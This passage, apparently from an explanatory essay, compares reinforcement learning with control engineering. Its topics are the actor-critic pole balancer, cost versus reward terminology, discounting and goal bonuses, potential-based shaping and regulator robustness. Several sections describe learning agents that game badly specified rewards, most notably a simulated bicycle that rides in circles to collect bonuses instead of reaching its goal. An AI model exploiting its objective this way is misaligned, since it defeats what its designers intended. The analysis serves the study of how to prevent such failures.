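where b is 1 for the current box and 0 for the others, and β is a number between 0 and 1.

The second unit, the *adaptive critic element*, predicts trouble. It has its own weight v for each box, and its prediction p(t) at step t is the weight of the current box. From two successive predictions and the failure signal, it calculates an internal reinforcement,

r̂(t) = r(t) + γp(t) − p(t−1),

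where γ is a discount factor. Both elements then learn from this number:

new w = w + αr̂e

new v = v + δr̂b̄.

Here α and δ set the speed of learning, and b̄ is a fading record of visits to each box. The program updates b̄ in the same way as e but leaves out the direction of the push.

Suppose γ is 0.95, and the critic predicts −0.2 for a box in which the pole is nearly upright and −0.8 for one in which it leans badly. A push that takes the pole from the first box to the second gives r̂ = 0 − 0.76 + 0.2 = −0.56, although the pole has not fallen. If the push was to the right, e is positive and w decreases, so the machine becomes less likely to push right in the first box. A push that brings the pole back to the first box gives r̂ = 0 − 0.19 + 0.8 = 0.61. If the pole falls from the second box, there is no next prediction, so r̂ = −1 + 0.8 = −0.2. The fall therefore changes the weights less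 than the earlier push that led to the second box.

The designer specifies the objective in terms of r, which is never positive. The action element is trained by a different signal, r̂, which another part of the same controller computes and which is often positive.

In terms of cost, a failure costs 1 and the critic estimates the cost-to-go. Reversing the signs of r and p also reverses the sign of r̂, so the first update rule subtracts αr̂e instead of adding it. Given the same random noise, the machine makes the same pushes as it does with rewards.

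### What the failure signal asks for

Each trial starts with the cart centered and the pole upright, and ends when the pole or the cart exceeds its limits. The program then clears the fading records but keeps w and v, which hold what it has learned. Longer trials are better, although the failure signal does not measure time.

Discounting makes longer trials preferable. If γ is 0.95, a failure 10 steps away contributes −0.60 to the return and one 100 steps away contributes only −0.006, so the return improves when the failure comes later. If γ were 1, every policy that eventually let the pole fall would get a return of −1, no matter how long it kept the pole up.

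The signal is also the same for a vertical pole and one that leans within the limits, whereas the regulator's quadratic cost penalizes every lean, however small. The two designers have therefore specified different tasks, even though both would say their machine balances a pole.

Politis and Licata, who worked at the Environmental Research Institute of Michigan with Air Force funding, tested the two-element controller independently. They wrote their own simulation, although the University of Massachusetts group had given them its program. They report an error in that program. Correcting it made learning impossible, because the pole reached its limit within a single sampling interval. They got around this by lengthening the pole from 0.25 to 10 meters, which makes it fall about six times more slowly.

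In a typical run with the long pole, the controller exceeded 10,000 steps in the 28th trial, and the researchers then stopped it. It had entered only 78 of the 162 boxes. That result is much better than the 4,000 steps after 100 runs that they quote for BOXES, but the longer pole makes the comparison unreliable. It is unclear whether the programming error affected the results that Barto and colleagues published. The rerun still confirms that the rules can find a working policy without a model.

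The researchers also found that the controller learned about equally well when it chose a push every 0.025 or 0.05 seconds, learned slowly at 0.15 seconds and failed to learn at 0.2. Politis and Licata found that a large amount of random noise slowed learning, although Barto had thought noise might help by taking the machine to more boxes sooner.

Once the machine had learned, the pole kept swinging within the limits, and the system repeated the same cycle of boxes. Politis and Licata explained this with control theory. Their controller always applied full force in one direction or the other, like the bang-bang controllers that interested Bellman, and such a controller circles its target if it can observe the state only at intervals. They predicted the same behavior for a simpler system, a mass that moves along a line. When they then trained the controller on that system, the mass ended up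 cycling through four boxes.

A machine could have "learned to balance a pole" without holding it still. Someone who heard the phrase and might have pictured a motionless pole could have corrected that picture by looking at the failure signal and the two available forces. Replacing "reward" with "cost" would not have helped, because a cost of 1 at failure also does not depend on how close the pole is to vertical.

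Politis and Licata wanted the method for radar, where the task is often to minimize an error. In one experiment, they defined failure as any step that increased X². By the 97th trial, the controller had learned to move from 3 to the minimum at 0 in steps of 0.2. They described the machine as "punished" when it failed, and they had no difficulty using it to minimize a function.

### Reinforcement, critics and hedonistic neurons

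Several people supplied the terms for this second approach, for different reasons. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, wrote about reinforcement in learning machines in the 1950s. His 1961 survey *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* describes reinforcement as making some part of a machine's recent behavior more or less prominent in the future, so the trainer selects among things the machine has already done. This is close to Skinner's usage, and Minsky acknowledged the connection.

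The electrical engineer Bernard Widrow and two colleagues called their method "punish/reward" in a 1973 paper on learning with a critic. A teacher gives the machine the correct answer for each input, but a critic only judges the outcome. Their example was blackjack, in which a player finds out who won but not which decisions were right. After a win, their program trained as though its decisions had been correct, and after a loss, as though the opposite decisions had been correct. According to Politis and Licata, a critic is more practical because engineers seldom know the correct response in advance but can often observe whether the output is moving in the right direction.

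Harry Klopf, a scientist at the Air Force's avionics laboratory, used psychological words more literally. He proposed that individual neurons are hedonists that seek a local equivalent of pleasure and avoid a local equivalent of pain. In Politis and Licata's summary, such a neuron adjusts its responses to make desirable inputs more frequent and undesirable ones less frequent. Klopf called it a *heterostat*, in contrast to a homeostat, which keeps a quantity at a set level, as an engineer's regulator does. His word "hedonist" therefore marked a mathematical difference between maximizing a quantity and holding it steady.

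The Air Force paid the Massachusetts group to find out whether Klopf's idea had any merit. Barto and Sutton (1981) reported on three years of this work in *Goal Seeking Components for Adaptive Intelligence*, which they called "an initial assessment". The pole served as a test for a single component. Barto and colleagues argued in 1983 that an adaptive element inside a network faces learning problems at least as difficult as this one. Such an element may also have to act long before it receives any information about the result. They were therefore using an engineering problem to support a claim about neurons, and they expected the machine to learn from sparse feedback, but they did not need to claim that it felt anything. A draft of the second edition of Sutton and Barto's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2016), is dedicated to Klopf's memory.

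Christopher Watkins was interested in how animals learn to behave efficiently when he wrote his 1989 Cambridge thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards*. The delay is the technical difficulty, because a choice may have its main effect long after the animal or machine makes it. His method, *Q-learning*, keeps an estimate Q(x,u) of the total reward from taking action u in state x and acting optimally afterwards. After each step, it moves the estimate part of the way toward the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

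In the room with the heater, suppose all the estimates start at zero. Heating at 19 degrees brings a reward of −1.5 and leads to 20 degrees, where all later rewards are zero. If the program moves its estimate for heating at 19 halfway toward that reward each time, the estimate goes to −0.75, then −1.125, and gradually approaches the correct value of −1.5, even though the program has no rule that heating adds one degree.

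This work combined engineering and psychology from the beginning. In a chapter, Barto, Sutton and Watkins (1990) treated a model of Pavlovian conditioning as a computational method for engineering problems. Barto remarks in a later handbook article, *Reinforcement Learning*, that in practice it is usually more important for a learning system to keep improving than to reach optimal behavior. This is a weaker goal than maximizing reward, which such a system is supposed to do.

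### Returning to the language of control

Sutton and Barto, who co-wrote the 1983 paper, later worked with Williams to describe reinforcement learning in control engineers' terms. *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control* (Sutton, Barto and Williams, 1991) was presented at a control conference in Boston and appeared in a control magazine the following year. In the title, "optimal" means that the task is to make some total as large or small as possible. "Adaptive" means that the controller adjusts to a system it does not fully know. "Direct" means that it adjusts its control rule without first estimating a model.

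An indirect method estimates a model and recomputes the controls from it at every step. For a linear regulator, this takes little computation, so learning the controls directly has little advantage. For a complicated nonlinear system, it can take a great deal, and Sutton and colleagues recommended reinforcement learning as a way to get an optimal controller with less computation. Watkins had shown that the estimates in Q-learning converge to the correct values if the controller keeps trying every action in every state and reduces its learning rate suitably. Sutton and colleagues warned that nobody yet knew how far such guarantees extended when a neural network, rather than a table, stored the estimates.

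They translated only part of their vocabulary. They wrote of a "controller" and a "control rule" but kept "reward", and they explained reinforcement by saying that an action becomes more likely after "a satisfactory state of affairs", which is nearly Thorndike's phrase. Apparently they saw no conflict between this language and the claim in their title.

In *Pole Balancing on a Real Rig Using a Reinforcement Learning Controller*, Jervis and Fallside (1992) tested the 1983 controller on a physical pendulum and found that it improved as it learned. They wrote that the original controller had balanced the pendulum "as a by-product of avoiding a cost signal". They called the −1 a cost instead of a reward, but the verb "avoiding" is still mentalistic. In *Adaptation and Learning*, Larsson (1993), of the control department in Lund, also reinterpreted BOXES and several game-playing programs in terms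 of automatic control.

Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis gave reinforcement learning a more control-minded name with their 1996 book *Neuro-Dynamic Programming*. The name drops "reinforcement", a word from the study of animals. "Neuro" refers to the neural networks that approximate the cost-to-go when a problem has too many states for a table. Barto's handbook article recommends the book to readers who want more mathematics.

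LaValle (2020), in *Terminology*, considers the name "neuro-dynamic programming" too specific because functions other than neural networks can be used for approximation, and small problems need no approximation. He traces the word "reinforcement" to the habit in machine learning of writing objectives as rewards, which makes good actions seem to bring positive reinforcement. He suggests that if objectives had been written as costs, people might have called the subject "decision-theoretic learning" or "cost-based learning". He considers "reinforcement planning" equally reasonable, because the program also computes a plan, and counts "simulation-based methods" among the most accurate names. He adds that all these names refer to the same idea.

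The psychological vocabulary contributes nothing to running these methods, but it may have contributed to their invention. Klopf was looking for a theory of the brain, and Watkins began with animals. The name "cost-based learning" might not have attracted the same researchers or led them to the same problems.

### The Half-Cheetah

The tutorial by Vernade and colleagues, published in August 2026, applies methods from both fields to one simulated robot. The Half-Cheetah is a flat, two-legged model of a running animal with six joints. In reinforcement learning, the usual task is to make it run as fast as possible, with no instructions about how to move its legs. Control engineers have often studied such robots by specifying a path for each joint's angle, which the controller has to follow closely.

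For the running task, the tutorial uses soft actor-critic, a modern relative of the 1983 pole balancer. One neural network, the actor, chooses the forces at the joints, while another, the critic, estimates the return. Barto, Sutton and Anderson also call their 1983 design an "actor-critic" in a retrospective, *Looking Back on the Actor-Critic Architecture*. The robot could run after about 200,000 simulated steps.

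For tracking, the tutorial uses model-reference adaptive control. The engineer specifies a reference model, a well-behaved system whose response the real one should copy. The controller measures the difference between the two responses and adjusts its settings to reduce it. In a demonstration on a simple system like a single joint, the damping drops to a hundredth of its original value halfway through. The controller retunes itself and continues to follow the desired path.

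The next experiment combined the methods. A policy was trained to run, its learning was stopped, and the damping in all six joints was later halved, as lubrication might do to a real robot. The ordinary policy's performance dropped sharply. In the combined version, the learned policy chose desired joint angles instead of forces, and an adaptive controller made the joints follow them. This version recovered well after the change because the robot could still use the same gait. The adaptive controller had to be modified to cope with the feet hitting the ground, and the modified version no longer has the mathematical guarantees of the linear one.

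Rewriting a reward as a cost, or a cost as a reward, does not change the task. A controller that minimizes negative speed still runs, and an agent that earns the negative of its squared tracking error still follows the path. The running task also has a natural cost. In the DeepMind Control Suite, the software that the robot comes from, the reward rises in proportion to speed up to 10 meters per second and then stays at its maximum of 1. Subtracting this reward from 1 gives a cost that reaches zero at 10 meters per second. Because every run has the same length, the added constant does not change which policy is best.

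What the designer knows beforehand matters more. Sutton and colleagues used a walking robot to make this point in 1991. An engineer may be unable to specify the path of each limb but can still require the robot to move forward, keep its balance and avoid damage. Within control engineering, they distinguished problems that come with a path to follow from problems that require finding one. They also noted that process engineers maximize yield and minimize energy use, so control engineers both maximize and minimize in the second kind of problem.

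Vernade and colleagues attribute the division between the fields to their working conditions. Researchers in reinforcement learning grew used to simulators, in which a robot can fall over millions of times, and compete on benchmark scores. Control engineers work on machines that can break, so they usually put stability before optimality and want a proof of safety. These conditions would favor different tasks even if everyone used the same word.

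Habit could still influence a person's choice of task, since an engineer who starts by writing down a cost may look for a target first. But the tutorial uses the terminology of reinforcement learning and maximizes value throughout its general treatment, and its adaptive controller still tracks a reference.

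## A robot that must reach a goal, with costs and with rewards

If vocabulary influences which numbers a designer writes down, the influence should show in a task that both fields treat as basic: getting a robot from a start to a goal. In *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) compare the two fields on this task. One of the four authors, LaValle, earlier suggested the name "cost-based learning". They prove that costs and rewards are interchangeable, then argue that habits common in reinforcement learning can stop the robot from reaching the goal.

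### Truecost

Georgiev and colleagues call cost and reward models "equivalent, almost". They prove that changing the sign converts one into the other for any objective that is a linear function of the costs of the individual steps. Such objectives include totals, discounted totals, long-run averages and the expected values of all three. The conversion would fail if the objective were to minimize the square of the total. A route that costs 3 beats one that costs 5, because 9 is less than 25, but reversing the signs leaves the squares unchanged, so maximizing selects the worse route.

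Costs and rewards differ in how people choose the numbers. Georgiev and colleagues say that engineers usually minimize a physical quantity such as time, energy or distance, or money in a business, while reinforcement learning researchers take inspiration from biology and imagine a robot that responds to Pavlovian rewards. They object that this picture encourages designers to invent reward functions that "motivate" the robot to act in ways the designers have already chosen.

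As a remedy, the paper proposes *truecost*, a cost that corresponds directly to the physics of the system or to money. Ideally, designers would not keep adjusting this cost until the algorithm did what they wanted. The paper also allows a "truereward" if it is something as concrete as profit.

This allowance weakens their complaint about the biological word, because both fields use measured numbers and invented ones. Howard's taxi driver maximized a reward, the fare minus expenses, which would count as a truereward. The engineer who balanced the pole minimized a cost but changed R because the motor was too noisy, an adjustment that a truecost should make unnecessary.

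Truecost also leaves some choices open. If a robot can save ten seconds by using 200 more joules, physics doesn't determine whether the trade is worthwhile. A business can put a price on both the time and the energy. The designer of a hospital robot that should keep its distance from patients has to assign a number to a near miss, and would probably revise it after watching the robot.

The learning algorithm works equally well with either sign. Georgiev and colleagues ran Watkins's Q-learning on grid mazes with costs, which only requires replacing the usual maximum over the next actions with a minimum. They compared it with a program that first explored the whole maze and then used Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way to find lowest-cost routes. In one maze, this program was about 135 times faster than the fastest version of Q-learning. Both programs minimized the same cost and started without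 a map, so the choice between costs and rewards cannot explain the difference. The faster program built a map and calculated a route from it, while Q-learning adjusted its estimates as it moved. The advantage also depends on actions always having the same effect, because Dijkstra's algorithm does not apply when their effects are random.

### A corridor and a discount factor

The paper's main objection is to discounting. Its example is a corridor with positions 0 to 5. The robot starts at 0 and moves one position left or right at each step, and the costs stop when it reaches 5. A left move from 0 hits a wall and leaves the robot at 0. A step from position x costs x + 1, so the cost per step rises toward the goal.

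Going straight to the goal costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. Pushing against the wall forever costs only 1 per step, but without discounting the total is infinite, so the robot should go to the goal.

With a discount factor α, the costs become

going: 1 + 2α + 3α² + 4α³ + 5α⁴

staying: 1 + α + α² + … = 1/(1 − α).

| Discount factor | Cost of going | Cost of staying at 0 forever | Best policy from 0 |
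|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11.43 | 10 | Stay |
| 0.95 | 13.11 | 20 | Go |
| 1 (no discounting) | 15 | Infinite | Go |

The best policy changes at a factor of about 0.916. Below that, the robot never arrives, even though the optimization has worked perfectly.

At 0.9, the robot's best action also depends on its position. From position 1, continuing to the goal costs 11.59 and returning to the wall costs 11, so the robot turns back. From position 2, continuing costs 10.65 and returning costs 12.9, so the robot goes on to the goal, and a designer who tested it only from there would not see the problem.

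Georgiev and colleagues prove more generally that whenever a robot can reach the goal but can also go around in a loop, some combination of positive costs and a discount factor makes looping forever the best policy. A discount factor close to 1 reduces this risk, but how close it has to be depends on the problem.

Relabeling the costs as rewards of −1 to −5 would not get this robot to its goal. Staying is worth −10 and going is worth −11.43, so staying is still better. Discounting can also be applied to costs as well as rewards. The authors trace it back to Bellman and call it "a kind of mathematical hack". It is common in reinforcement learning because researchers often study tasks without an end, where an undiscounted total could be infinite. For tasks that end, the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) treats discounting as optional. It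 also describes the discount factor as part of the objective, so changing it from 0.95 to 0.9 changes the task.

Sometimes the discounted task is the right one. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) points out that a discount factor can represent a chance that the process ends at each step, such as when a robot breaks down. In the corridor, a factor of 0.9 would mean a 10% chance of a breakdown after every step, so the robot would have a 66% chance of lasting long enough to incur the cost of 5 for the final step. A breakdown costs nothing in this model and stops further costs just as reaching the goal does, so waiting for one at the wall has a lower expected cost than going to the goal. If the designer would mind having a broken robot at the wrong end of the corridor, the cost function should include a cost for that outcome.

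Discounting has the opposite effect on a reward. Suppose the steps have no cost and the robot receives a reward of 1 on arrival. With a discount factor of 0.9, going is worth 0.9⁴ = 0.66 and staying is worth 0, so the robot goes, as it would with any positive factor. In general, discounting makes it better to collect rewards early and incur costs late. This was useful with the pole because the designers wanted to postpone the failure.

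The corridor example goes wrong partly because it uses a control-style objective, with a cost for every step and no reward at the end. Offering a single reward at the end, as people often do in reinforcement learning, would have avoided the problem, but it would also have changed the objective. A discounted reward makes the robot take the route with the fewest steps, even if a longer one has a lower total cost.

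### Goal bonuses for a robot that starts again

Designers can also avoid infinite totals by minimizing the average cost per step. Georgiev and colleagues apply this to a robot that jumps back to the start whenever it reaches the goal. On each arrival it receives a bonus, which they write as a negative cost. They ask when the best policy for this endless task is also the best for a single trip.

Let L be the cost of a trip, S the number of steps, including the jump back, and B the bonus. The average cost per step is (L − B)/S. The trip with the lowest cost L must have a lower average than every other trip and any loop that avoids the goal.

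Suppose the lowest-cost route to the goal has a total cost of 10 and takes 10 steps. A shortcut over rough ground takes only 5 steps but has a total cost of 15. The robot can also circle in a corner at a cost of 0.1 per step.

| Bonus | Average cost, cheapest trip | Average cost, shortcut | Average cost, quiet corner | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.1 | Circle in the corner |
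| 15 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | Take the cheapest trip |
| 30 | −2 | −3 | 0.1 | Take the shortcut |

The robot never goes to the goal if the bonus is too small. If the bonus is too large, the robot does better by taking the high-cost shortcut, because it then gets the next bonus sooner. Any bonus between 9 and 20 gives the intended result.

When all the other costs are positive, a bonus equal to the cost of the lowest-cost trip always works. That trip then has an average cost of zero, while every higher-cost trip and every loop has a positive average. But the designer has to know that trip's cost before the robot has found it.

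### Adding a constant to every step

Adding a constant to the reward or cost of every step doesn't change the best policy when all runs have the same length, as with the Half-Cheetah. But it can change the best policy greatly when the robot's actions determine how long a run lasts.

Suppose a robot can end its run by reaching a door in 5 steps or by driving off a ledge in 1 step, which does 10 units of damage. It can also wait until the run ends after 20 steps. The rows below differ only in the constant.

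| Reward per step | Reach the door | Drive off the ledge | Wait | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −5 | −11 | −20 | Door |
| +1 | 5 | −9 | 20 | Wait |
| −4 | −20 | −14 | −80 | Ledge |

A positive reward per step makes the robot more inclined to linger. A cost per step makes it more inclined to finish, and by any available means if the cost is large enough. If the constant applied to all 20 steps, including those after the door or the ledge, every total would change by the same amount and the robot would still go to the door.

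A person's vocabulary could plausibly affect the result here. Someone who thinks of reward as something pleasant may want to give the robot a little at each step for behaving well, while someone who thinks of cost will probably start at zero and add penalties. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of reward functions generated by language models, warns that such repeated bonuses can favor longer runs or a delayed ending. But Sutton and Barto's maze robot receives a reward of −1 per step, as a control engineer might also arrange it.

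### The bicycle that rode in circles

Reinforcement learning has its own classic example of a bonus that went wrong. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle, first to stay upright and then to reach a distant goal.

*Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Randløv, 1998), a popular article in Danish about teaching a computer to ride a bicycle, describes the first task. At each step, the program received measurements of the bicycle's lean and of the position and speed of the handlebars. It chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to shift its weight to one side. The only feedback was a punishment when the bicycle fell. In the first 151 attempts of one run, the longest ride was 7 meters. On average, the program fell about 500 times before it could balance for 1,000 seconds.

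Randløv uses words like "punishment" freely, but she also explains what they mean. She writes that an agent is a mathematical abstraction, although it helps to picture a small tin robot, rather like an old vacuum cleaner. In her example of a machine that overheats, the agent acts to lower the temperature only because high temperatures have led to punishment. She adds that the designer expects an agent that maximizes the reward signal to solve the task.

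That expectation failed when the bicycle had a goal. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the program for driving toward the goal but did not punish it for driving away. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes their report that the bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point. On each circle, it collected rewards while heading toward the goal and lost nothing while heading away. Randløv and Alstrøm recognized that their reward function had rewarded this behavior and went on to solve the task.

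Course slides from Brown University (2024) describe another way the bicycle can end up riding in circles. If the designer adds a reward for balancing, the accumulated balancing reward may exceed the reward for arriving, and turning toward the goal may risk a fall. In that case, the bicycle does better to keep circling.

Shaping rewards like these get their name from animal training. Randløv and Alstrøm say that reinforcement learning had adapted ideas from behavioral psychology for this kind of problem. But an animal trainer watches the animal and can stop rewarding an early step once it has served its purpose, while a fixed reward function keeps rewarding it. According to the Brown slides, constantly adjusting rewards may be practical with a pet or a child but is not clearly practical with a robot.

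The bicycle would still circle if the bonus were translated directly into a negative cost for every step toward the goal and zero for every step away. But a control engineer might well have assigned a cost to the distance from the goal at every step, as the regulator does for the lean of the pole. Circling near the start would then have led to a high total cost. The habits of control would probably have helped here, just as the habit of offering a reward would have helped in the corridor.

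The researchers offered bonuses because a program that gets a reward only on arrival has to reach the goal by accident before it can learn anything from that reward, and a beginner on a bicycle is unlikely to do this. Measuring the true cost more accurately would not solve this problem. An engineer with a model does not need bonuses because he or she can work backwards from the goal.

### Bonuses that preserve the best policy

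Klassen illustrates the bicycle's problem with four places in a row and a goal beyond the last one. Each move between neighboring places gives a reward of −1, and the move into the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for each move toward the goal. A move forward then gives 2 and a move back still gives −1, so the bicycle can go forward and back without limit, earning 1 each time. Subtracting 3 for each move back fixes this, because the round trip then gives −2, as it did originally.

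Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a general rule. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the *potential*, to each state s. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is

F(s,a,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where a is the action and γ is the discount factor. The theorem is that every best policy for the task with this bonus is also a best policy for the original task, and vice versa.

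To see why, add up the discounted bonuses for the first two steps of a run through states s₀, s₁ and s₂:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀).

The terms with Φ(s₁) cancel. In a longer run, everything cancels except the potentials of the first and last states. If the run never ends, discounting makes the last term vanish. If it ends, the designer has to set the potential of every final state to zero, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains. Either way, the bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀), whatever the robot does.

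*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects a common misunderstanding of this result. A robot can still earn positive bonuses on individual steps of a loop, but looping cannot raise the discounted total of its bonuses. For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and the potential is minus the number of steps to the goal. A robot that stands still ten steps away earns 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 at every step, which gives a discounted total of 10 over an endless run. A robot that goes straight to the goal also earns a discounted total of 10, so the bonuses give it no reason to stand still.

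The theorem also explains why adding a constant to the reward at every step can cause trouble. With γ = 0.9, a potential of −10 in every state gives a bonus of 1 at every step. If the run ends, the final state has a potential of zero, so the bonus for the last step must be 10, which is 1 for the step itself plus the discounted value of all the later bonuses the robot will miss. Adding 1 to every step without this larger final bonus makes ending the run less attractive.

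Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of bonus for moving between states may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the problem. Georgiev and colleagues cite this paper when they complain about rewards that "motivate" a robot, although its method lets designers add such rewards without changing the task.

A designer can choose a good potential by estimating cost. In one experiment that Klassen summarizes, a robot receives a reward of −1 for each step across a grid, and its moves succeed 80% of the time. The potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. Since the distance divided by 0.8 is roughly the number of steps the robot still needs, the potential is an estimate of the cost-to-go with the sign reversed. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a program that starts with the potential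 as its initial estimates makes the same updates as one that starts without it and receives the bonuses. The designer can therefore replace the bonuses with an initial estimate of the remaining cost.

Control engineers who tune Q and R have a different safeguard. As long as all the weights are positive, the pole's regulator incurs no cost only when the pole is upright, the cart is at rest in the center and the motor is off. Changing the weights alters how the system reaches that state but not the state itself, so it cannot make endless circling the best policy.

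The theorem of Ng and colleagues guarantees only that the best policy stays the same, and a learning program starts with much worse policies. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) considers a robot that has to reach a goal without entering lava, which ends the run. Entering the lava is never the best choice, but the paper predicts that safe bonuses will increase deaths early in training, while the robot still moves almost at random. With the potential from the example above, a robot ten steps from the goal would receive a bonus of 10 for stepping into the lava, because the run ends there and the final potential is zero.

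## Wrong objectives in feedback regulators and a racing boat

A perfectly computed policy can still behave badly if the designer has specified the wrong objective or has the wrong model of the system. Control engineers discussed both problems in the 1960s and 1970s, and one of their best-known warnings is about the model. A well-known warning about the objective comes from reinforcement learning, where a simulated boat outscored human players without finishing the race.

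### Which feedback laws are optimal for some cost

Engineers designing regulators normally chose a cost and calculated the feedback law that minimized it. In 1964, Rudolf Kalman instead started with a feedback law and asked whether it minimized any cost. Bellman and Kalaba had asked nearly the same question in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control* (1963) and solved some simple cases.

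If there is no restriction on the cost, every control law is optimal for some cost. Suppose a controller applies a force u = −1.5x, where x is the deviation from the target. This law is optimal for the cost (u + 1.5x)², because following it keeps the cost at zero, the lowest possible value. An engineer therefore can't judge how well a system works just from knowing that it minimizes some cost.

The question becomes more interesting when the cost has the usual form for a regulator, with one penalty for deviation and another for force. Suppose a deviation grows by itself at a rate equal to its size, and the force adds to that rate:

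rate of change of x = x + u.

With the law u = −kx, the deviation shrinks if k is greater than 1. Let the cost per second be qx² + u², where q is positive. The total cost from a deviation x is then

(q + k²)x² / (2(k − 1)),

which is smallest when k² − 2k = q. A penalty of q = 3 gives k = 3, and q = 8 gives k = 4. Every positive q gives a k greater than 2. The law with k = 1.5 also brings the deviation back to zero, but it would be optimal only if q were −0.75, which would mean paying the system to deviate.

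Kalman's general result covers linear systems with a single control and a fully measured state. According to the summary in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems* (Obermayer and Muckler, 1965), a control law is optimal exactly when feedback reduces the effect of variations in the system's components. Obermayer and Muckler wanted to apply the idea to people operating machines, to find out what an operator who performs optimally is minimizing. Their calculations were inconclusive.

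They also doubted that engineers could write down the right cost. They called defining optimal performance "a fundamental problem" and noted that when designers adjusted the weights by trial and error, the real criterion was their own judgment. Nearly a decade later, Casti (1974), in *A Note on the General Inverse Problem of Optimal Control Theory*, wrote that designers still commonly had trouble choosing a criterion that accurately reflects the system's objectives. He also showed that when a system has fewer controls than state quantities, several costs usually lead to the same law, so an observer who knows the law cannot tell which cost the designer had in mind.

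Control engineers knew that their objectives were imperfect. Obermayer and Muckler expected this to lead to wasted effort, since an engineer might find the best control law by a narrow standard that nobody cared about. They did not describe a regulator that would exploit a mistake in its cost function.

### Gain and phase margins

One reason for this relative calm is that a regulator with badly chosen weights still stabilizes its system, with a safety margin that engineers measure in two ways. The *gain margin* is the factor by which the controller's response could be multiplied before the system became unstable. If a steady wave at some frequency travels around the feedback loop and returns with its original strength, the *phase margin* is the extra lag at that frequency, in degrees of a 360-degree cycle, that would make the wave sustain itself.

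In the example, suppose the motor delivers m times the commanded force. The deviation still shrinks as long as mk is greater than 1. Since every optimal k is greater than 2, the system stays stable even if the motor loses half its strength or is too strong by any amount. At k = 2, the phase margin is exactly 60 degrees, and the longest delay the system can tolerate is 0.6 seconds. A larger k increases the phase margin but also makes the system react faster, which shortens the tolerable delay. At k = 4, the margin is 76 degrees and the longest tolerable delay is 0.34 seconds.

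The same limits of one half and 60 degrees hold for every linear-quadratic regulator that adjusts its force continuously, measures the whole state and has positive weights. MIT's *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* adds the condition that no term in the cost multiplies the state by the force, which rules out (u + 1.5x)². A controller that acts only at intervals has smaller margins. The one-dimensional regulator in the pole-balancing discussion, with u = −1.62x, stays stable only if the motor delivers between 0.62 and 1.85 times the requested force. Postlethwaite (2000), in *Re: question about robustness of LQR controllers*, notes that the margins approach the continuous ones as the controller samples more often.

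The guarantee also covers only certain errors. Holmberg's *Comments on "A Revisit to the Gain and Phase Margins of Linear Quadratic Regulators"* discusses an example in which the gain margin becomes arbitrarily small when the system itself varies.

### Doyle's counterexample

Sensors often measure only part of the state, and they add noise. Engineers then use a *Kalman filter*, which predicts the state from a model and corrects the prediction with each measurement. Combining this filter with the regulator gives a *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* controller, where "Gaussian" describes the assumed noise. If the model is exactly right, no other controller has a lower expected cost.

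The regulator's margins were well known by the late 1970s, but nobody had settled whether the combined controller had any guaranteed margins. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978), whose three-word abstract reads "There are none," showed that it did not.

His example has two state quantities:

rate of change of x₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w

rate of change of x₂ = x₂ + u + w.

The noise w has intensity σ. A sensor measures only x₁, with noise of intensity 1, and the cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The optimal controller adds its estimates of x₁ and x₂ and multiplies the sum by −f, where f = 2 + √(4 + q). The filter corrects both estimates by d times the difference between the measured and estimated x₁, where d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

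Now suppose the motor again delivers m times the requested force, while the filter continues to assume that m is 1. Doyle showed that the system can be stable only if

1 + (1 − m)df > 0,

which means that m must be less than 1 + 1/(df). If q and σ both equal 1, then f and d are both 4.24, and the limit is 1.056. A motor just 6% too strong makes the system unstable. A similar calculation gives the lower limit.

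| q and σ | Stable range of m, both quantities measured | Stable range of m, with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Above 0.47 | 0.921 to 1.056 |
| 100 | Above 0.16 | 0.938 to 1.007 |
| 10,000 | Above 0.02 | 0.990 to 1.0001 |

When both quantities are measured, a higher penalty on deviation widens the range of motor strengths the regulator can tolerate. With the filter, raising q and σ together narrows the range by bringing both limits closer to 1. No choice of q and σ makes this design safe, because f and d are always greater than 4, so it can never tolerate a motor more than 6.25% too strong.

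Doyle pointed out that this contradicted "modern control folklore". Engineers had often reduced the weight on force or assumed more noise to make a design less sensitive, but here both changes made it more sensitive. He advised them to test the margins of each design. He also suggested designing the filter as if there were extra noise. The filter would then no longer be optimal for the actual noise, but it might tolerate errors better. In his example, if the designer assumes very strong noise that acts only on x₂, the combined controller recovers nearly all of the regulator's range.

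The specified objective did not cause this failure. When m is 1.06, the deviation and the cost both grow without limit, so someone monitoring either would notice the failure. The weakness comes from the filter's wrong assumption about the motor, and calling the controller an agent and the negative of its cost a reward would not have made that weakness easier to predict. If any word encouraged too much confidence, it was probably "optimal", because the controller was optimal only for the system in the model.

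### A boat that circled in a lagoon

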